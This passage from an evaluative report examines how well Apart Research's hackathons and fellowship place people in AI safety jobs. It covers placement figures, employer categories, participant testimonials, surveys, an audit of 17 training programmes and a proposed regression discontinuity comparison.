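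The 29% figure is right only if all 30 people were fellows. Some of Apart's success stories are about people it describes only as hackathon participants, so the real share of fellows may be lower. It may also be higher, because recent fellows have had little time to find a job and Apart doesn't know what happened to everyone. The total of 105 fellows was the same in both counts, so Apart may have updated one number without the other.

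The 0.6% rate, 30 placements out of 5,000, has a worse denominator. Repeat entries and sign-ups probably inflate the 5,000, and many participants may never have wanted a new career. The 30 placements may also represent fewer than 30 people, since one former fellow has worked at two of the organisations Apart mentions and could have been counted twice.

Apart has been open about its poor records. In 2023, in the comments on one of Apart's funding requests, a donor suggested that it follow participants' careers. Kran replied that Apart had lacked the capacity and that its data was "not comprehensive data at all". In late 2024, Apart said it would track placement rates and long-term careers. A year later, JaimeRV wrote that Apart had collected only limited data on people at local sites and was trying to improve. Organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had reported several career changes that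 may not be included in the 30. Apart's list of achievements in October 2026 included more than 8,700 participants and more than 100 fellows, but did not mention placements.

### Which jobs count as AI safety

In his 2025 reply to a donor, Kran named 16 employers of former participants, plus an AI safety start-up that one of them had co-founded. Whether they all count depends on how broadly one defines AI safety. The table gives one way to sort them.

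| Kind of employer | Named by Kran |
|---|---|
| Mainly AI safety | METR, Cooperative AI Foundation, Aintelope, AI Safety Cape Town, Successif |
| Builds AI models, so it depends on the job | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, EleutherAI |
| Interpretability or AI security company | Martian, Leap Labs, Gray Swan AI, HiddenLayer |
| Unclear, or mainly other work | AI for Animals, Sentient Foundation, Suav Tech, Human Intelligence |

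Between five and about twelve of the 16 would qualify, depending on how strictly one counts. The difference matters most at the large AI companies, where one former participant might test models for dangerous abilities and another might make them more capable. Kran gave no job titles for those companies, but he did for Martian, which took on four people, some of them to lead a new interpretability team. If all four are among Apart's 26 placements from that time, Martian accounts for 15% of them.

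Kran listed seven training programmes separately: MATS, ERA Cambridge, ARENA, LASR, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal Research and Constellation. Getting into one is a good sign, but the person is still a trainee and may never get a job in the field. Apart doesn't say whether its total includes these trainees.

Apart also hires its own participants. In 2023, Kran named Apart first among the places where people had found jobs, followed by ARC Evals (now METR) and Oxford. Akash Kundu, the former fellow from India, is now an evaluations engineer in Apart's Research Division. His job is clearly AI safety work, but hiring by Apart itself is weaker evidence that other employers value the training.

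### What participants credit to Apart

Sami Jawhar's move to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, is probably the best evidence that the hackathons lead people into AI safety work. JaimeRV attributes the move largely to a hackathon project. The 2025 appeal almost certainly refers to Jawhar when it describes a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who entered a March 2024 hackathon that Apart ran with METR, and then joined METR full-time "largely because of our event". His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, lists him as an author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025.

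Jawhar did get a job at METR. The claim that the hackathon led to it comes from Apart rather than from Jawhar or METR, but it is easy to believe, because METR wanted people who could write tests for AI systems and the hackathon let it watch participants do that for a weekend. As an experienced engineer, Jawhar might have found METR anyway, perhaps a year later.

Before FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, hired Philip Quirke as a project manager, he said that if he got a job in the field, "it will be because of Apart Lab's help". JaimeRV describes him as an IT professional with no AI experience who went on to write five papers, win $90,000 in grants and become a research lead at Martian. FAR.AI's profile *Philip Quirke* confirms both employers and mentions that he had been a software architect and had managed teams of up to 30 people. The Fellowship may have given him the knowledge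 of AI and the contacts he needed, but he already had many of the skills a project manager needs.

Others make smaller claims. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Fellowship had saved him 1.5 to 2 years. Joseph Miller, a full-time interpretability researcher by 2024, said that the hackathons, which had introduced him to the subject and to a collaborator, "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his change of career. Nora Petrova said they led her to apply to LASR Labs, where she co-wrote a paper that a NeurIPS workshop accepted. A former student of Brazil's Condor Camp used a hackathon project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss programme.

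These people generally say Apart made them faster or gave them a first contact, which is more credible than if they had all said it made their careers. But Apart chose the stories, mostly to raise money, and a participant who spent six months on a paper and then failed to find work is unlikely to appear in them. Kran wrote during the 2025 appeal that the team had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered and had used too few in earlier applications.

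### One hackathon followed for six months

The March 2024 hackathon with METR gives a better idea of the usual outcome, because Apart reported on the whole group. Its 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tests of AI systems, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working implementations. Ten participants, or 6%, became fellows. Six months later, six fellows were moving into AI safety from technology and cybersecurity careers, and four were still students.

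The six are 3.6% of the participants. Apart wrote that they were "transitioning", so some may not have had a job yet. But it said nothing about the 158 who did not become fellows, and a few of them may have found AI safety work by another route.

The ten fellows formed five research projects, and NeurIPS workshops had accepted two of them by late 2024. One was *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, a critique of how Meta tested its models for cybersecurity risks. Apart later presented it to Meta's own team, and JaimeRV says the paper helped Apart's staff get invited to a workshop at the EU AI Office.

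Less has been reported about what happened to the participants. Jawhar is the only one whom Apart's later accounts clearly link to both this hackathon and a job, and it is unclear whether he was one of the ten. Zainab Ali Majid, who left digital forensics and founded Asymmetric Security after her fellowship, fits the description of someone leaving cybersecurity, but Apart doesn't say which hackathon she entered. A short update on all ten would be more informative than more testimonials and would probably take Apart only an afternoon to write.

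### What participants said in surveys

Apart has also asked participants about their plans. It has changed the question over the years, so the answers don't form a trend.

| Year | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stated probability of working on alignment rose by 12.5% on average | Not given; 15 took part |
| 2023 | Stated probability of an AI safety career rose by 9.15% | Not given |
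| 2024 | Influence on the decision to pursue an AI safety career: 5.7 out of 10 | Not given |
| 2026, Bogotá only | 14 of 16 trying to move into AI safety | 16 of the 33 who came |

The first two results are ambiguous. Someone who began with a 20% chance of working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would end at 32.5% if Apart meant percentage points, but at 22.5% if it meant a relative increase. Participants also gave these estimates around the time of an exciting weekend, and Apart does not report asking them again.

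In 2024, participants gave Apart's hackathons 8.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend them. The net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiastic respondents minus the percentage of unhappy ones, was a high 64. The score for career influence was much lower, at 5.7. Participants evidently enjoyed the weekend more than it changed their plans, so the recommendation scores are weak evidence about careers.

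The result from Bogotá looks far stronger, with 14 of 16 respondents trying to enter the field, but another 17 of the 33 people who came did not answer. The share among everyone who came would be 42% if none of those 17 were trying to enter the field, and 94% if all of them were. The true share is probably lower than 14 out of 16, since nine people had left by Sunday, and people who leave early are less likely to fill in a survey or to want a career in the field.

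Gelves advises taking the result with "a pinch of salt". He had favoured applicants who already knew something about AI safety, and he doesn't report how many were trying to enter the field before they arrived. Apart also hadn't yet chosen which teams would continue when he published his account, so respondents had a reason to sound committed. Nine of the 16 said they were continuing their project or starting related work, which is more useful because someone can check it later.

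Even people who sincerely plan to move into AI safety work often fail to do so. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and they will compete with one another for junior posts. A beginner from Bogotá who starts applying this year may need to complete several more programmes before anyone hires them.

Apart chose one of the 19 projects from its hackathon sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, Mexico, for its Fellowship, according to AI Safety México, which ran both sites. The team had proposed a way to measure how vulnerable a middle power is in AI, and regulations to protect it. With about three people to a team, that is roughly three of the 65 who attended. None of them has a job from it yet, but most sites can't report a fellowship place for a team with no earlier AI safety research.

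### An audit of 17 programmes

Apart's weak evidence is normal for the field. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programmes that train or recruit people for it, including Apart, MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and none had set its measures of success before a group of participants began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

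The auditor was sympathetic, since most of these programmes are small and their staff have no training in evaluation. But without a comparison, nobody can estimate the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have got there by another route and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Programmes sometimes ask participants about other routes, but none of the 17 had published anything about who else the employers could have hired.

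In an alumni survey by MATS, a well-funded research programme, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The response rate was 46%. The auditor thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS's results may partly reflect whom it selects. Apart's fellows usually work unpaid, but most keep their jobs, so they give up less than they would by joining MATS without a stipend.

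In one of many replies to the audit, a MATS staff member said that MATS's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In an earlier survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the program had brought forward a publication by more than six months. This defence also applies to Apart, given what Marks and Miller said about speed. The auditor welcomed the defence because researchers can measure how long people take to get their first job and compare that with the time taken by people who missed out.

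Another commenter pointed out that programmes save employers work by screening candidates. The auditor agreed that this could be valuable even if everyone hired would have found a job anyway, and suggested asking hiring managers what the same search would have cost them. Apart has an unusually strong case for this benefit because METR could see what participants produced in a weekend before deciding whom to approach, which is better information than a CV.

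The disagreement over exceptional participants is harder to settle. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said the organisation ran them mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who might have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the last person admitted with the first person rejected would miss those three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the admission cutoff.

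That answer is fair for a programme whose best applicants have offers from three others, but less convincing for Apart. A brilliant engineer in a city with no AI safety group may have no other way into the field, and Apart runs open hackathons largely to find such people. The auditor conceded that comparing applicants near the cutoff could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but might not show whether a programme should exist.

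Some commenters wanted to go further and admit people by lottery. The MATS staff member objected that mentors choose their own fellows and would not accept weaker ones, and that the field has too little time to spend on experiments. Studying past applicants avoids both problems because nobody has to change whom they admit. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

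### How Apart could compare its own teams

Apart already has judges' scores for its hackathon reports, so it could compare the teams just above its cutoff for an invitation with those just below it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the two groups are almost equally good, so that later differences between them come mainly from the invitation.

Schipper found that his own judging was inconsistent. If other judges are similar, whether a team lands just above or just below the line is partly luck, which is unfair to the team but useful for comparing the two groups. Apart would have to check that its staff follow the scores. If they pass over a high-scoring team because it seems uncommitted, the groups differ in commitment as well as luck.

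The auditor suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Much of this information is public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so Apart would not depend on survey responses. It would need past participants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores this way. Apart should also publish its definitions and method first. Otherwise it could run the analysis privately and release only a flattering result. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know who got an invitation.

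The main difficulty is the small sample. If the ten teams on each side of the line in the September 2026 hackathon had three people each, there would be 30 people per group. Suppose three people from the group below the line and six from the group above it later work in AI safety. The rate would be twice as high above the line (20% versus 10%), but a difference of three people could easily be chance.

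To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, Apart would need about 200 people in each group, and somewhat more because teammates influence one another's careers. It would have to pool at least seven hackathons as large as September's. Its older records would not be enough, since it had only 105 fellows by November 2025. With about 100 people per group, it could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 25% but would probably miss a smaller one. Most invited teams also stop before the Fellowship, which would dilute any benefit from the longer programme.

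The auditor recommends that Apart pool its results with those of other programmes, though Apart would then learn less about its own. If a small study found no difference, the Fellowship could still have had an effect.

The comparison also would not measure the effect of the hackathon itself, because the teams below the line attended it too. That would require a comparison with people who wanted to attend but did not. Many of the 971 people who signed up in September presumably never took part, but they may have been less interested. The about 120 applicants whom Gelves turned away in Bogotá are a better group, because they had all described a project and he could look up what they are doing in 2028. He would have to allow for having picked the better-prepared applicants, and for anyone he rejected who entered from home instead.
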